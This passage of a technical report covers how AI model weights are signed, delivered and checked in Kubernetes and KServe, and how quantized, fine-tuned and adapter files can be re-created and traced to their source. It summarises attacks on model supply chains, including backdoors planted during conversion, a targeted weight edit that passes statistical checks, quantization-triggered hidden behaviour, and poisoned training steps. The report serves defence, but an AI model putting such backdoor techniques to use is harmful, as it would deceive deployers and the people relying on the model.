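Batching saves the most space in the log, but signers have to wait for a batch to fill and every user needs new software. In all three prototypes, the signature on the model itself still uses an older algorithm. Publishers would need their own ML-DSA keys to change that.

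New algorithms can fail too. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic reported a serious attack on HAWK, a candidate post-quantum signature algorithm that no production system used. Anthropic also said that separate research lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the kind of mathematics ML-DSA relies on, though that research has no practical effect on today's systems.

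Publishers can protect against one algorithm being broken by signing with both an old and a new one, but only if deployers require both signatures to pass. If a deployer accepts either one, an attacker who can forge the weaker signature can delete the stronger. The deployer must also set the permitted algorithms in its own rules. Trail of Bits cites login software that read the algorithm from each token, and some versions accepted forged tokens marked "none".

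### Signing existing models again

Moving a model to a new signature algorithm doesn't require retraining it or changing its files. Example Labs would take the files from its archive, check them against a digest it trusts, and sign the manifest with a new key. A deployer that already has the model needs only the new signature file, which is a few kilobytes, and a reliable way to learn the new key or identity.

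Both signatures can remain available while deployers update their software, but the new one adds no protection against forgery until a deployer stops accepting the old one on its own. Similarly, Hurst points out that software that trusts a certificate authority's new root is still exposed if it also trusts an old one that attackers can forge.

Keys in hardware may be harder to replace. Garrett notes that most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA. He suggests that a weaker key in one of these devices may still be safer than a stronger one on disk, as long as breaking the key is harder than extracting it from the chip. Only a small group of people knows how hard it now is to break P-256. A model publisher should be more cautious than the owner of a single device, because one forged release could reach thousands of deployers.

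Publishers should sign old models again while they can still trust the existing signatures. An executive order from June 2026 gives the US government's most important systems until 2031 to adopt post-quantum signatures, but many open models will no longer have an active publisher by then. A hub could check those models now and add its own post-quantum signature, which would show that the files haven't changed since the hub checked them.

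## Checking a model when it is deployed

A signature protects users only if a program checks it and refuses to run the model when the check fails. Many publishers leave this step to the user. IBM, for example, gives users of its signed Granite models a command to type. This works for an engineer trying out a model, but not for a server that starts automatically to handle extra traffic. Harbor's *Cloud-Native AI Model Management and Distribution for Inference Workloads* describes companies that manage their software packages carefully but fetch model weights with improvised scripts or copy them by hand between storage systems.

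The Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking a model right after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it into memory. It adds that a deployer's rules can cover more than the signature does, for example by banning pickle, a Python file format that can run code when a program opens it.

### How a model enters a Kubernetes cluster

Many deployers run models on Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs programs across a cluster of machines called nodes. Programs run in containers, which are isolated compartments that start from a packaged set of files called a container image. Kubernetes starts containers in small groups called pods, and the containers in a pod can share a folder called a volume.

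Suppose a hospital wants to run a model from Example Labs, the hypothetical publisher from earlier sections, using KServe, a widely used system for serving models on Kubernetes. The model then goes through these steps:

1. An engineer submits a short description of the service, which includes the model's address. KServe accepts addresses in cloud storage, on ordinary websites and on Hugging Face, among others.
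2. KServe asks Kubernetes to create a pod. Before accepting the request, Kubernetes passes it to admission controllers, which are programs that can change or reject it. KServe's own controller adds a download component called the storage initializer.
3. Kubernetes picks a node. The kubelet, a Kubernetes program on that node, has the container images downloaded and starts the pod.
4. The storage initializer runs as an init container, which has to finish before the main containers can start. It downloads the model to the pod's shared volume and exits.
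5. The model server starts, reads the files into memory and begins answering requests.

Good tools can check the signatures of container images at step 2. But the model usually isn't in a container image, because companies update models and server software at different times. The model arrives at step 4, after the admission controllers have finished. The hospital could therefore verify every program in its cluster and still load weights that nobody has checked.

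### Four delivery paths

*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (July 2026), by KServe contributor Georgii Kliukovkin, compares four ways to deliver a model. In three of them, the deployer first packs the model into an OCI image, the standard format for container images. The CNCF, which hosts Kubernetes, publishes a specification for this called ModelPack (CNCF, 2025).

| Delivery path | What downloads the model | Copy stays on the node | An admission check can cover the files |
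|---|---|---|---|
| Modelcar: an extra container holds the model | Container runtime | Yes | Yes |
| Image volume: Kubernetes mounts the image as a read-only folder | Container runtime, at the kubelet's request | Yes | Yes |
| The storage initializer fetches the image | Storage initializer | No | No |
| The storage initializer fetches loose files from storage or a hub | Storage initializer | No | No |

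The modelcar is the oldest of the three image-based methods. It needs an extra container that keeps running for as long as the model server does. An image volume doesn't need the extra container, but it requires a recent cluster, because Kubernetes has enabled the feature by default only since version 1.35. Kliukovkin wrote KServe's support for image volumes, which the project has accepted. He also wrote the third method, which was still under review in July. He describes the fourth method, loose files, as the usual one.

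The paths also differ greatly in speed. With a 140-gigabyte model already on the node, a new pod gave its first prediction after 11.7 seconds with an image volume and 15.8 seconds with a modelcar. Loose files took 40.7 minutes because the storage initializer downloaded the whole model again. On a node that had never held the model, loose files were faster, taking about 39 minutes compared with 76 for an image, because the container runtime writes everything to disk twice, first to save the image and then to unpack it. Deployers who often add and remove servers therefore have a reason besides security to switch to image volumes.

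### Why a check before the download is not enough

An admission controller can verify an image volume because the pod's description can identify the image by its digest. The controller verifies the signature for that digest, and the container runtime later accepts only content that matches the digest. Engineers often use a tag instead, such as "latest", which the image's owner can move to a different image at any time. *ImageValidatingPolicy*, from the documentation for the widely used admission controller Kyverno, recommends a setting that replaces each tag with the digest of the image it currently points to.

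When a model is stored as loose files, the pod's description contains only their address. Suppose the hospital's admission controller looks up the model at 09:00:00, finds a valid signature from Example Labs and accepts the pod. At 09:00:10 an intruder replaces the files in the storage bucket, and at 09:00:20 the storage initializer starts downloading them. The address hasn't changed, so the replacement goes unnoticed. The controller could have added the expected digest to the pod's description, but this would help only if the storage initializer checked the downloaded files against it.

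In the third path in the table, image-checking tools don't check the model, even though it is an OCI image, because the storage initializer downloads it. The model's address appears in the pod only as a setting for the initializer. The tools don't read that setting, and they finish before the download starts.

In July, Kliukovkin noted that admission controllers needed custom configuration even to detect images used as volumes. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a working example from the autumn. Mikhalev's Kyverno policy accepts a model only if it comes from the cluster's own registry, its address includes a digest, and it is signed with the operator's key. Every day, and after every change to the system, he submits seven test pods, and the cluster must accept one and reject the other six, each for the right reason. The cluster also rejected a correctly signed model because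 its signed component list included a licence that the site doesn't allow. This demonstration system is evidence that current tools can perform these checks, but it doesn't show how many companies use those tools.

An admission controller's settings can also leave gaps. Kyverno can deny a pod that breaks a rule or just report it, and one signature-checking example in its documentation only reports violations. A deployer who copied that example unchanged would still run unsigned images. Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller* describes another controller that by default checks only the namespaces (separate areas within a cluster) that an administrator has labelled for checking.

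### The check proposed for KServe

Kliukovkin proposed that the storage initializer check loose files before the model server starts. Every downloaded byte already passes through this component, and KServe had recently added a related feature to it, decrypting models inside protected hardware. The deployer could require a particular digest, an acceptable signature, or both.

For digest pinning, the deployer puts the expected digest in the service's description. A model is usually a folder, so this is the digest of its manifest. The storage initializer hashes the files it has downloaded, makes a new manifest and tests whether

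H(manifest of the downloaded files) = pinned digest

Checking the digest catches corrupted files, a compromised storage system, and an address that now leads to a different model, but it also catches harmless changes. If the hospital downloads the latest version of a Hugging Face repository and Example Labs corrects a typo in the README, the digest changes. Pods already running continue, but the next one fails to start. To avoid this, the hospital should request a fixed version of the repository as well as pinning the digest. Kliukovkin acknowledges that his design doesn't yet handle changing Hugging Face versions well.

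To verify a signature, the deployer specifies the location of the signature file and the signer to accept, identified by either a public key or an account and its identity provider. The verification policy also includes the model's name and, where possible, its version, to stop an intruder from substituting another model or version that Example Labs has signed.

Both checks assume that attackers may control the storage system or the network but not the cluster. Someone who can edit the service's description can enter the digest of a malicious model. The hospital therefore has to restrict who may change these descriptions and should record every change.

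The proposal leaves modelcars and image volumes to admission controllers, which can already check them. It would not cover images fetched by the storage initializer until a later stage, although no other component can check those images.

### Why a missing signature has to count as a failure

In "enforce" mode, the storage initializer reports an error if a check fails, and the pod never starts. It also fails closed, meaning it does the same if it can't complete the check, for example because the signature file is missing, it can't get the keys, or the checking program crashes.

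Accepting unsigned models would make the check useless against an intruder in the storage system, who could not practically forge Example Labs' signature but could easily delete the model.sig file. A crash during the check must also block the model, because an attacker may be able to cause one with an unusually large or malformed file. Crashes also happen without an attacker. During Kliukovkin's tests, the 140-gigabyte download exceeded the storage initializer's memory limit, and the system repeatedly killed the initializer until he quadrupled the limit.

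Failing closed lets an intruder who controls the storage system stop new pods from starting. Kliukovkin accepts this denial of service as the right trade-off. It gives the intruder little extra power, because deleting the weights would have the same effect. Dependence on outside services is a more serious problem. If the storage initializer had to fetch Sigstore's root keys at every start, a network failure could prevent the hospital from replacing a broken server. Keeping local copies of the keys and the last verified model reduces this risk, and a hospital that can't do without the model for an hour needs both copies before it turns on enforcement.

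In "warn" mode, the pod starts even if the model fails the check, and KServe records the failure for administrators. This helps a company discover which of its services use unsigned models before it begins blocking them. It doesn't protect anyone, because an altered model is already answering requests when the warning appears. Kliukovkin therefore wants companies to use this mode only for a limited period. They could move one namespace at a time to "enforce" mode, and only administrators of the whole cluster could change a namespace's setting, so that a team whose model failed the check couldn't switch it off.

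The proposal was still under review in July 2026, and it is unclear whether KServe has adopted it since. *Announcing KServe v0.18* (Spolti, 2026) does not list a check of model signatures among the April release's features, but that release came before the proposal. Deployers should assume that nothing checks loose files until they have confirmed that their version of KServe does.

### What hashing adds to the download time

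Companies would be tempted to turn off a check that noticeably delayed each new server. Kliukovkin measured the delay on a rented Amazon machine with eight virtual processors, 32 gigabytes of memory and a disk limited to about 131 megabytes per second. The storage system ran on the same machine, so internet speeds didn't affect the results. The test models were the size of typical models with 1, 7 and 70 billion weights but consisted almost entirely of random bytes, which doesn't affect how long downloading or hashing takes.

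One test compared a plain download with two ways of computing a SHA-256 digest. In one, the software hashed the data as it arrived. In the other, it downloaded everything and then read it back from the disk to hash it.

| Model size | Plain download (seconds) | Hashing during download | Hashing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GB | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 14 GB | 190.3 | 190.4 | 203.6 |
| 140 GB | 2,220.4 | 2,219.8 | 3,406.8 |

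Hashing the largest model during the download changed the time by less than 0.1%, which is within the normal variation between runs. Hashing it afterwards added 53.4%, or nearly 20 minutes. The 2-gigabyte runs were too short and variable to be very reliable.

The separate pass was slow because the 140-gigabyte model didn't fit in the machine's memory, so the software had to read it all from the disk again. This took twenty minutes, or about 118 megabytes per second, which is close to the disk's limit.

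Hashing during the download added no time because the download was slow. The 140 gigabytes arrived at about 63 megabytes per second, and one processor core can compute SHA-256 much faster than that. A single core probably could not keep up in a data centre that delivers several gigabytes per second to each server, so the software there would have to hash several pieces of the model at once.

Hashing during the download checks only the bytes that arrived over the network. A separate pass that reads the files back also detects errors made in writing them to the disk. A deployer can detect those errors without a separate pass by hashing during the download and again when the model server loads the files.

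The experiment used a single node with local storage, so it didn't test fifty nodes downloading a model at once. It also measured only hashing, not signature verification. Verification is probably quick, as it was in the tests by Sigstore's developers, but fetching keys over a network could take longer.

### Changes after the check

Once the storage initializer has finished, the verified files stay in the pod's shared volume. Kliukovkin's design gives the model server read-only access, so a flaw in the server wouldn't let an attacker rewrite them. But another container in the same pod, such as a log collector, or an administrator who can run commands inside the pod may still have permission to rewrite them. Security engineers call this gap between checking something and using it a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

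Restarts lengthen the gap between checking the files and loading them. If the model server crashes, Kubernetes can restart that container without running the init containers again. The server then reloads the files from the shared volume, perhaps weeks after the only check. Suppose an intruder gains access to the hospital's pod on a Tuesday and edits the chat template. The running server has the old template in memory, so the edit has no effect until the server crashes on Friday and loads the new template when it restarts.

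A cache, which keeps a copy of a model for later use, can cause a similar problem. A deployer may record that a model has passed to avoid hashing 140 gigabytes again. If the deployer stores that record under the model's address, an intruder can replace the files at that address, and the deployer would treat the new files as approved. Kliukovkin therefore says that such records must use the digest. Even then, the record proves only that files with this digest once passed, and the deployer still needs some assurance that the cached copy hasn't changed.

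Sharing a model cache between teams also means that one tampered file can affect every team that loads it. According to Spolti, KServe 0.18 lets each namespace have its own model cache instead of sharing one across the cluster. This is meant to let teams manage their models independently, but if each cache also has its own storage and permissions, someone who breaks into one team's cache can't alter the files that other teams load.

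### The model validation operator

Deployers can use the Sigstore project's model validation operator without waiting for KServe to change. It adds a signature check to pods on any Kubernetes cluster. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* explains how it works. The deployer first creates a rule that specifies the expected signer and the locations of the model and its signature file. An engineer then adds a label to the description of each pod that needs the check. When Kubernetes receives a pod with this label, the operator adds an init container that runs Sigstore's model-signing library. The pod can't start the model server unless the signature and files pass.

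Red Hat lists the operator in its software catalogue, although Sigstore introduced it as an early version under rapid development. It suits a model already stored on a volume the cluster can reach. Kliukovkin objects that it doesn't support KServe's download addresses or settings and can't pin a digest. It can also be hard to combine with a download at start-up, because its init container has to run after the one that fetches the files.

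The label is the weakest part of the design because a pod without it starts unchecked. Adding the label to a running pod has no effect until Kubernetes recreates the pod. An engineer could forget the label, and an attacker with permission to create pods would leave it out on purpose. A cluster administrator can fix this with a separate admission rule that rejects any model server without the label.

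Engineers can also weaken the check for a single pod. Sigstore's *Model Validation Controller*, the operator's manual, lists pod annotations that override the general rule. One makes the check skip certain files. Another makes it accept files that the signature doesn't cover, which could include a chat template added by an intruder. The overrides are useful when a server writes temporary files into the model's folder, but a deployer that relies on the operator should restrict who may use them.

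### Repeated checks, checks at loading, and memory

The operator can repeat its check while the model is running, for example every ten minutes. If a later check fails, the operator logs the error and marks its own container as not ready. Kubernetes then normally stops sending requests to the pod, but it doesn't shut down the model server.

The right interval between checks depends on the size of the model and the speed of the disk. Reading 140 gigabytes took nearly 20 minutes on the machine in the KServe study, so checking every ten minutes would be impossible there, and checking hourly would keep the disk busy about a third of the time. With hourly checks, a change made at a random moment would go unnoticed for half an hour on average before the next check began. The longer intervals that Sigstore advises for production are hard to avoid with large models, but they make the check less useful.

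Repeated checks also examine the files on disk, which may differ from what the server is using. Many servers copy the whole model into memory at startup, so a changed file has no effect until the next restart, and a repeated check can catch the change before then. Other servers read parts of the file from disk as needed, so a change could affect their answers before the next check.

Checking the model as it loads fits the problem better. The model server hashes each piece of the file while reading it into memory, and starts answering only if the final digest matches. This repeats the check at every restart, however long ago the download was, and needs no extra read because the server has to read the files anyway. The server must hash the same bytes that it loads, to avoid the gap in Intel's sample code, which opened the file twice. However, each kind of model server needs its own support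 for this, whereas an init container works with all of them.

None of these checks detects a change in memory after loading. The Rowhammer attacks described earlier flipped bits in a graphics processor's memory and left the files on the disk intact, so the files would pass every later check while the model gave wrong answers. A hardware fault can have the same effect. Restarting the server would remove the error by loading a fresh copy, but the deployer would first have to notice it.

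GPUThor showed that error correction doesn't stop every such attack. To detect changes that error correction misses, software would have to hash the weights in the graphics processor's memory at intervals while the model runs. The Sentry system can hash weights there, but each pass takes time that the processor could spend answering requests.

Model servers often change how weights are stored as they load them, for instance by splitting them across several graphics processors or reducing their precision. The bytes in memory then no longer match the publisher's manifest, even when nothing has gone wrong. The deployer therefore has to record its own digests immediately after loading a verified model and compare later digests with those.

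## Signatures after a model is converted or fine-tuned

Many deployers run a modified version of the model the publisher signed, such as a smaller copy, a version retrained for their own field, or a blend with other models. The publisher's signature doesn't match any of these, even if the changes were honest.

Suppose a hospital wants to run Example Labs' model on an ordinary workstation and downloads a 4-bit GGUF copy that a volunteer made. Changing the format alone changes the digest, because GGUF arranges the weights differently. Quantization changes the numbers too. The software divides the weights into small blocks and stores each weight as a short whole number, or code, with a scale that the block shares:

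weight ≈ scale × code

Quantizing the weights 0.70, −0.31 and 0.12 with a scale of 0.1 produces the codes 7, −3 and 1, which the model server later reads as 0.7, −0.3 and 0.1. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new data, which changes its weights. Merging calculates new weights from those of several models, for instance by averaging them. All three produce new weight files whose digests don't appear in Example Labs' manifest.

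### What the converter's signature shows

If the volunteer signs the GGUF file, the hospital can check that it came from the volunteer's account. But the hospital still can't tell whether the volunteer converted Example Labs' weights faithfully or added a backdoor, because a dishonest converter's signature would also verify. The hospital can't use Example Labs' signature to check the conversion either, since it covers different files.

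The problem is smaller when publishers convert their own models. IBM's *gguf* describes an automated pipeline that converts the company's Granite models to GGUF, tests them and publishes the results. A hospital that already trusts IBM for the original model doesn't have to trust anyone else to convert it.

If the file comes from a third party, the hospital could repeat the conversion and compare digests. Software developers already check ordinary programs this way. In one release of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, over 96% of packages are byte-for-byte identical when rebuilt from source code. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, tested whether the same approach works for quantized models.

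### What 198 popular repositories disclose

In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. For each one they read the header of a representative file and searched the model card, the page where the publisher describes the model. A repository passed if it disclosed everything needed to make the file again:

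- the full-precision weights
- the version of the quantization software
- the importance matrix, if the publisher used one
- the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used to build the quantization software

An importance matrix is a set of statistics about how much each weight matters, collected by running the model on sample text. The software uses these statistics to avoid the rounding errors that matter most.

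None of the 198 repositories passed. The full-precision weights and any importance matrix were obtainable for 148 of them, or 75%. That figure is generous because it includes any repository that names a base model with public weights, which for a fine-tuned model are the parent's weights, not its own. Only 111 repositories met a stricter rule that the repository itself must contain the full-precision GGUF file.

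The result of 0 out of 198 measures what publishers disclose, not whether anyone could re-create the files. GGUF has no standard field for the build environment, so no file could have passed on its header alone. Publishers could have put the details in their model cards, but only 19 gave the software version and none gave the compiler, processor type or arithmetic settings. A checker can also guess the build environment and see whether the digest matches, which worked for at least three of the 198 files. For 44 of the files, Liu and Tsai didn't establish that the build environment makes any difference.

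### Re-creating eight files

They then tried to re-create files from four Qwen models, all converted by the publisher bartowski, who discloses more than most. Each repository includes the full-precision GGUF file and the importance matrix, and its card gives the version of llama.cpp, the open-source program that did the quantization. They chose two files from each repository, one in the mostly 4-bit format Q4_K_M and one in the 8-bit format Q8_0. Using only this published information, they reproduced one of the eight files.

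The missing information included the recipe, which is the precision assigned to each tensor, or table of weights, in the model. "Q4_K_M" names a preset recipe, but for the three newer models bartowski had used a different one that kept some tensors at 32 bits and raised others to five, six or eight. The model card doesn't mention this, though a checker can copy the recipe from the header of the published file.

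The other missing detail was a compiler setting called floating-point contraction. The smallest model's Q4_K_M file shows that both details matter. The table gives how many of its 335 tensors matched exactly on arm64, the processor family Apple uses, and on x86, which most PCs and servers use.

| Information used | arm64, default build | arm64, contraction off | x86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card only | 140 | 260 | 260 |
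| Model card and recipe | 193 | 335 | 335 |

With the recipe and the right setting, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of the eight files exactly on x86 and five on arm64. The two extra failures on arm64 were harmless because each involved a single tensor with blocks of zeros, which the two processor families store as different codes that both mean zero.

The file that failed on both was the Q4_K_M version of the largest model, which has 7 billion weights. It came from an older release of llama.cpp, whose build adapts to the processor of the machine that compiles it. The researchers tried six builds, and the best matched 170 of the file's 339 tensors, so they didn't find bartowski's build environment. That isn't evidence of tampering, but a hospital in the same position couldn't rule it out.

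A checker also needs the publisher's own importance matrix. When Liu and Tsai recalculated one from the same sample text, none of its 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was about 0.006%, yet using the new matrix changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the quantized file.

The trial started from bartowski's full-precision GGUF files, not Qwen's released files. A dishonest converter could alter the full-precision copy and then quantize it correctly, and the final file would pass the check. To rule this out, a checker must also repeat the earlier conversion. The researchers did this for one other repository and got an exact match.

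### Why two honest builds disagree

Computers keep a limited number of digits, so they round after almost every calculation. To work out a × b + c, some programs multiply, round, add and round again. Others use a combined instruction that rounds only once, at the end. For example, a program that keeps three significant digits calculates 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 as 0 if it rounds the product, 1.0201, before subtracting, and as 0.0001 if it rounds only at the end.

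Such differences can change the result of quantization, though they rarely matter when a model is answering questions. The quantization software tries several scales for each block and keeps the one with the smallest error. When two scales are almost tied, a difference in the last digit can decide which one it keeps, and a different scale can lead to different codes.

Liu and Tsai quantized the same model on an Apple M4 and on an x86 Linux machine. Repeated runs on one machine always produced identical files, but files from the two machines differed in three of the four formats tested. Only Q8_0, which doesn't search for a scale, matched. Apple's compiler had used the combined instruction by default, while the x86 build had not. When Liu and Tsai turned it off, the files matched in all four formats.

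The change made almost no difference to quality. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750, or 0.06%. That is too small to distinguish from chance, although the measurement covered only one model in one format. The setting isn't the default in llama.cpp. In July 2026, a developer with the username theadamdanielsson proposed making it the default, and the proposal was still open in September.

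### Why a close match is not enough

If a hospital compares a file with its own conversion but doesn't know how the converter built the software, it has to allow for every difference that an honest build might cause. Liu and Tsai simulated tampering by moving randomly chosen codes up or down by one. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, an attacker could change about two million of them without exceeding the differences between honest builds.

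A targeted attack needs far fewer changes. Editing only the weights that represent one word made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The edits stayed below the thresholds of all three statistical tests, though an exact comparison would catch every one of them. The attack worked on two of the three prompts tested, which is enough to show that a small difference can matter.

### A signed list of inputs

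Liu and Tsai therefore propose that converters sign a manifest of everything that went into the conversion:

| Input | What the manifest records |
|---|---|
| W: full-precision weights | Their digest |
| θ: recipe | The precision of each tensor |
| C: importance matrix | Its digest |
| M: other contents | The tokenizer, chat template and descriptive data |
| E: build environment | The software version, compiler settings and processor type |

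An independent rebuilder repeats the conversion T, calculating Q′ = T(W, θ, C, M; E), and compares the digest of Q′ with that of the published file Q. The rebuilder signs the result of the comparison and adds it to a transparency log, so the hospital can look it up without repeating the conversion. One honest rebuilder is enough to expose a false file, provided the correct output is unique.

The hospital also has to trace W back to Example Labs. If W is the signed original, the hospital can look for its digest in Example Labs' manifest. If W is the volunteer's full-precision GGUF copy, the volunteer has to document that conversion in the same way.

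Little of this needs new technology. The tool ggufpacker already packages the inputs and re-creates files exactly on different machines, and in-toto statements and Sigstore's log could hold the signed results. Quantization with llama.cpp runs on ordinary processors, so rebuilding is affordable for a volunteer or a hub. But none of the signing and record-keeping standards that the researchers examined requires converters to record the importance matrix as an input, or the build environment in enough detail for someone else to re-create it.

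### Checking a random sample

A rebuilder could save work by re-creating only some blocks of the file. If an attacker has altered m of its N blocks, and the rebuilder makes k random checks, the chance of hitting at least one altered block is:

P = 1 − (1 − m/N)ᵏ

Suppose an attacker has altered 1,000 of a file's million blocks. Each check has a 99.9% chance of landing on an unaltered block, and the chance that all 3,000 checks do so is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The rebuilder therefore has a 95% chance of detecting the tampering after checking 0.3% of the file.

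The method works much less well against an attacker who changes very little. The formula allows the rebuilder to pick the same block twice. Avoiding repeats helps somewhat, but a 95% chance of detection still takes about 260,000 checks if the attacker has altered ten blocks, and 950,000 if only one.

Sampling also saves less downloading than it seems to. To re-create a block, the rebuilder needs the corresponding original weights and must check that they are genuine. If the publisher signed a single ordinary digest of all the weights, the rebuilder can check it only by downloading all of them, about 14 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights. Liu and Tsai therefore prefer to re-create the whole file.

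### What an exact match cannot catch

Exact re-creation shows that the converter followed the recorded steps, but the original model may be malicious. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab et al., 2025) presented the first attack that uses GGUF quantization to bring out behaviour hidden in the full-precision model. Rounding makes such attacks possible. With a scale of 0.1, the nearly identical weights 0.149 and 0.151 become 0.1 and 0.2. An attacker who plans for many such jumps can prepare a model that behaves well in tests but badly after quantization.

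Even an honest converter would produce the malicious file, and anyone who repeated the conversion would get the same file. Liu and Tsai ran the attack's public code on a small model in a preliminary test and couldn't get it to work, so the attack may take some skill. Deployers should still test the quantized version they intend to run, as well as the original.

The manifest also doesn't show whether the converter chose its inputs well. A malicious chat template would be listed in it, and anyone rebuilding the model would reproduce the template. The study covers only llama.cpp. Some other quantization methods run on graphics processors, where exact re-creation may not be possible.

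### Signed lineage

Most fine-tuned models have no record that would let anyone repeat the training, but a deployer can at least find out who says they made the model and from what. In a signed lineage, each party that changes a model signs a claim containing the digest of what it started with and the digest of what it produced. Suppose a company called MedTune adapts Example Labs' model to medical records, and the volunteer then quantizes MedTune's version. The digests here are invented and shortened:

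| Signer | Starting model | Resulting model |
|---|---|---|
| Example Labs | – | a41c |
| MedTune | a41c | 7be0 |
| Volunteer | 7be0 | 93d5 |

The hospital hashes its file, gets 93d5 and follows the claims back to Example Labs. At each step it verifies the signature and checks that it trusts the signer for that job. A merged model has several starting models, so its lineage branches.

The claims could still be false. The volunteer could start from an altered copy and sign a claim that names 7be0. Repeating the quantization would reveal this, but nobody can normally repeat MedTune's fine-tuning, so the hospital has to trust the company's claim. The signature does prevent MedTune from later denying that it made the claim.

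Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* that a claim about training should identify the data, code, software environment, training settings and type of processor, and give the digest of the result. The deployer's system would quarantine a model whose evidence is incomplete. The paper is a position paper and doesn't report any tests of the system.

Checking the signatures of dozens of parties seems unlikely to become a significant bottleneck, though Spoczynski and Melara worry that it could. At the speed Sigstore's developers measured, checking 50 signatures would take about a third of a second, much less time than deciding whether to trust 50 different signers. The hospital also has to hash only the final model.

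Today, lineage on Hugging Face mostly depends on a tag in which uploaders name the base model. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) used these tags to trace 16,977 models that a security scanner had flagged. It found that 136 of them were the base for 419 other models, 43 of which the scanner had also flagged. A publisher that discovers a fault in a model needs a list of the models derived from it to warn their users. But uploaders can omit the tag or name the wrong model, so the true number of derived models may be different.

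Where no signed record exists, researchers can examine the models themselves for signs that they are related. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) looks for patterns in the weights that survive further training, and *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) compares changes in the weights with changes in the knowledge the models contain. These tests can help expose someone who passes off another company's model as their own. They are less useful for detecting tampering, because adding a backdoor to a model leaves it closely related to the original.

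Per-layer digests, as in *Sentry*, can show which layers MedTune did not change, but the retrained layers could still contain anything. Quantizing the model afterwards would change every layer's digest.

### Adapters

Many developers leave the base model's files alone and publish an adapter, a small file of adjustments. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. To adjust a table of weights W, it adds the product of two much narrower tables, A and B, multiplied by a scaling factor s:

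W′ = W + s × B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, so together they contain only 65,536 numbers. Adapters for a 16-gigabyte model can therefore be as small as 13 megabytes.

Adapters work well with signatures because they leave the base files unchanged, so Example Labs' signature on those files stays valid. The adapter's author signs only the adapter file, which is small. But two valid signatures don't show that the files belong together, and an adapter can perform badly with the wrong base model.

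Mismatches between adapters and base models are common. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) checked whether each of 80 randomly sampled public adapters named the expected base model and changed it by a meaningful amount. Only 7.5% passed, and 66% of those that loaded had the wrong base. One adapter was listed on the hub for Llama 3.1, but its configuration file named Llama 3. Merging it into Llama 3.1 with other adapters lowered the model's score on a test of school mathematics by 21.7 percentage points. The score fell by only 9.2 points when an adapter made for the right base was used instead.

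These were probably mistakes rather than attacks. The check also compares only names, so it can't distinguish a renamed copy of the right model from a different model. An adapter's signed claim should therefore include the digest of its base model, so that the deployer's software can refuse any other base. Spoczynski and Melara also call for a cryptographic link between an adapter and its base.

Linking an adapter to its base doesn't make the adapter safe. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that people download adapters and use them immediately, with no established review, and that backdoors in them are hard to find by inspection. Users of an online service also can't see which adapter it applies. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a service that uses hardware attestation to show users that it applies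 the intended adapter to the agreed base model and tokenizer.

### Why repeating the training is harder

Quantization handles each block of weights once, but training has thousands of steps, each starting from the result of the previous one, so a difference in the last digit affects every later step. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in parallel, and different types of processor add them in different orders, which can change the rounded result. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 gives 1.00, and adding 0.004 again still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01 after rounding.

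In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed these differences for a whole training run. Their company, Gensyn, wrote software that adds numbers in the same order on every processor and never uses the combined multiply-and-add instruction. It also calculates each random number from a seed and a position, so the result doesn't depend on how many machines share the work. The team used it to train a model with 1.6 billion weights and published the data, the code and a copy of the model saved every 100 steps.

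Anyone can now repeat a single step of that run on an ordinary computer and get exactly the published result. Repeating the whole run on one machine is impractical, so Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to check different steps. Together, the volunteers would have to check nearly every step, because a small sample would probably miss a single poisoned one. If a dishonest trainer had poisoned one of 50,000 steps, a volunteer who checked 100 at random would have a 0.2% chance of finding it.

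Exact training also took about five times as long as ordinary optimised training, so the team could train on only about a tenth as much data as a comparable open model had used. *CertiSum* (2026) pursues identical results across different machines for training in a 4-bit format, so the slowdown may shrink. For now, a company like MedTune has little commercial reason to accept it.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes a check that takes less computation. As the model trains, a second program records a compact fingerprint of the weights and a digest of the data at each step, and occasionally repeats a step to confirm the result. The program signs these records and links them in a chain, so nobody can change an old one unnoticed. With this check, training a model with 2 billion weights took at most 19% longer than usual.

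This program's weakness is that it runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the trainer can't extract or imitate it, which is a strong assumption about someone who controls the computer. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) would replace that assumption with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a trainer prove that it followed a procedure without revealing its data. Such proofs are still slow. In one system that Liu and Sharma cite, each training step takes up to a second for a model with 10 million weights, and an 8-billion-weight model is 800 times larger.

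## What a valid signature does and does not show

A valid signature shows that a particular signer approved a particular statement about a model, but not that the statement is true. A deployer can test some statements on its own machines but has to trust the signer about others.

### Three kinds of signed claim

The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes three kinds of signed claim about a model. An integrity claim gives the model's digest. A provenance claim describes how the model was made and from what. A property claim covers anything else about the model, such as a test score.

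| Claim | Example | Who can truthfully sign it | What a deployer can check alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | "This model has this digest" | Anyone who has the files | All of it, by hashing its own copy |
| Provenance | "We trained this model with this code on this dataset" | Whoever ran the training, or a system that recorded it | The signature, and the digests of any inputs it can get |
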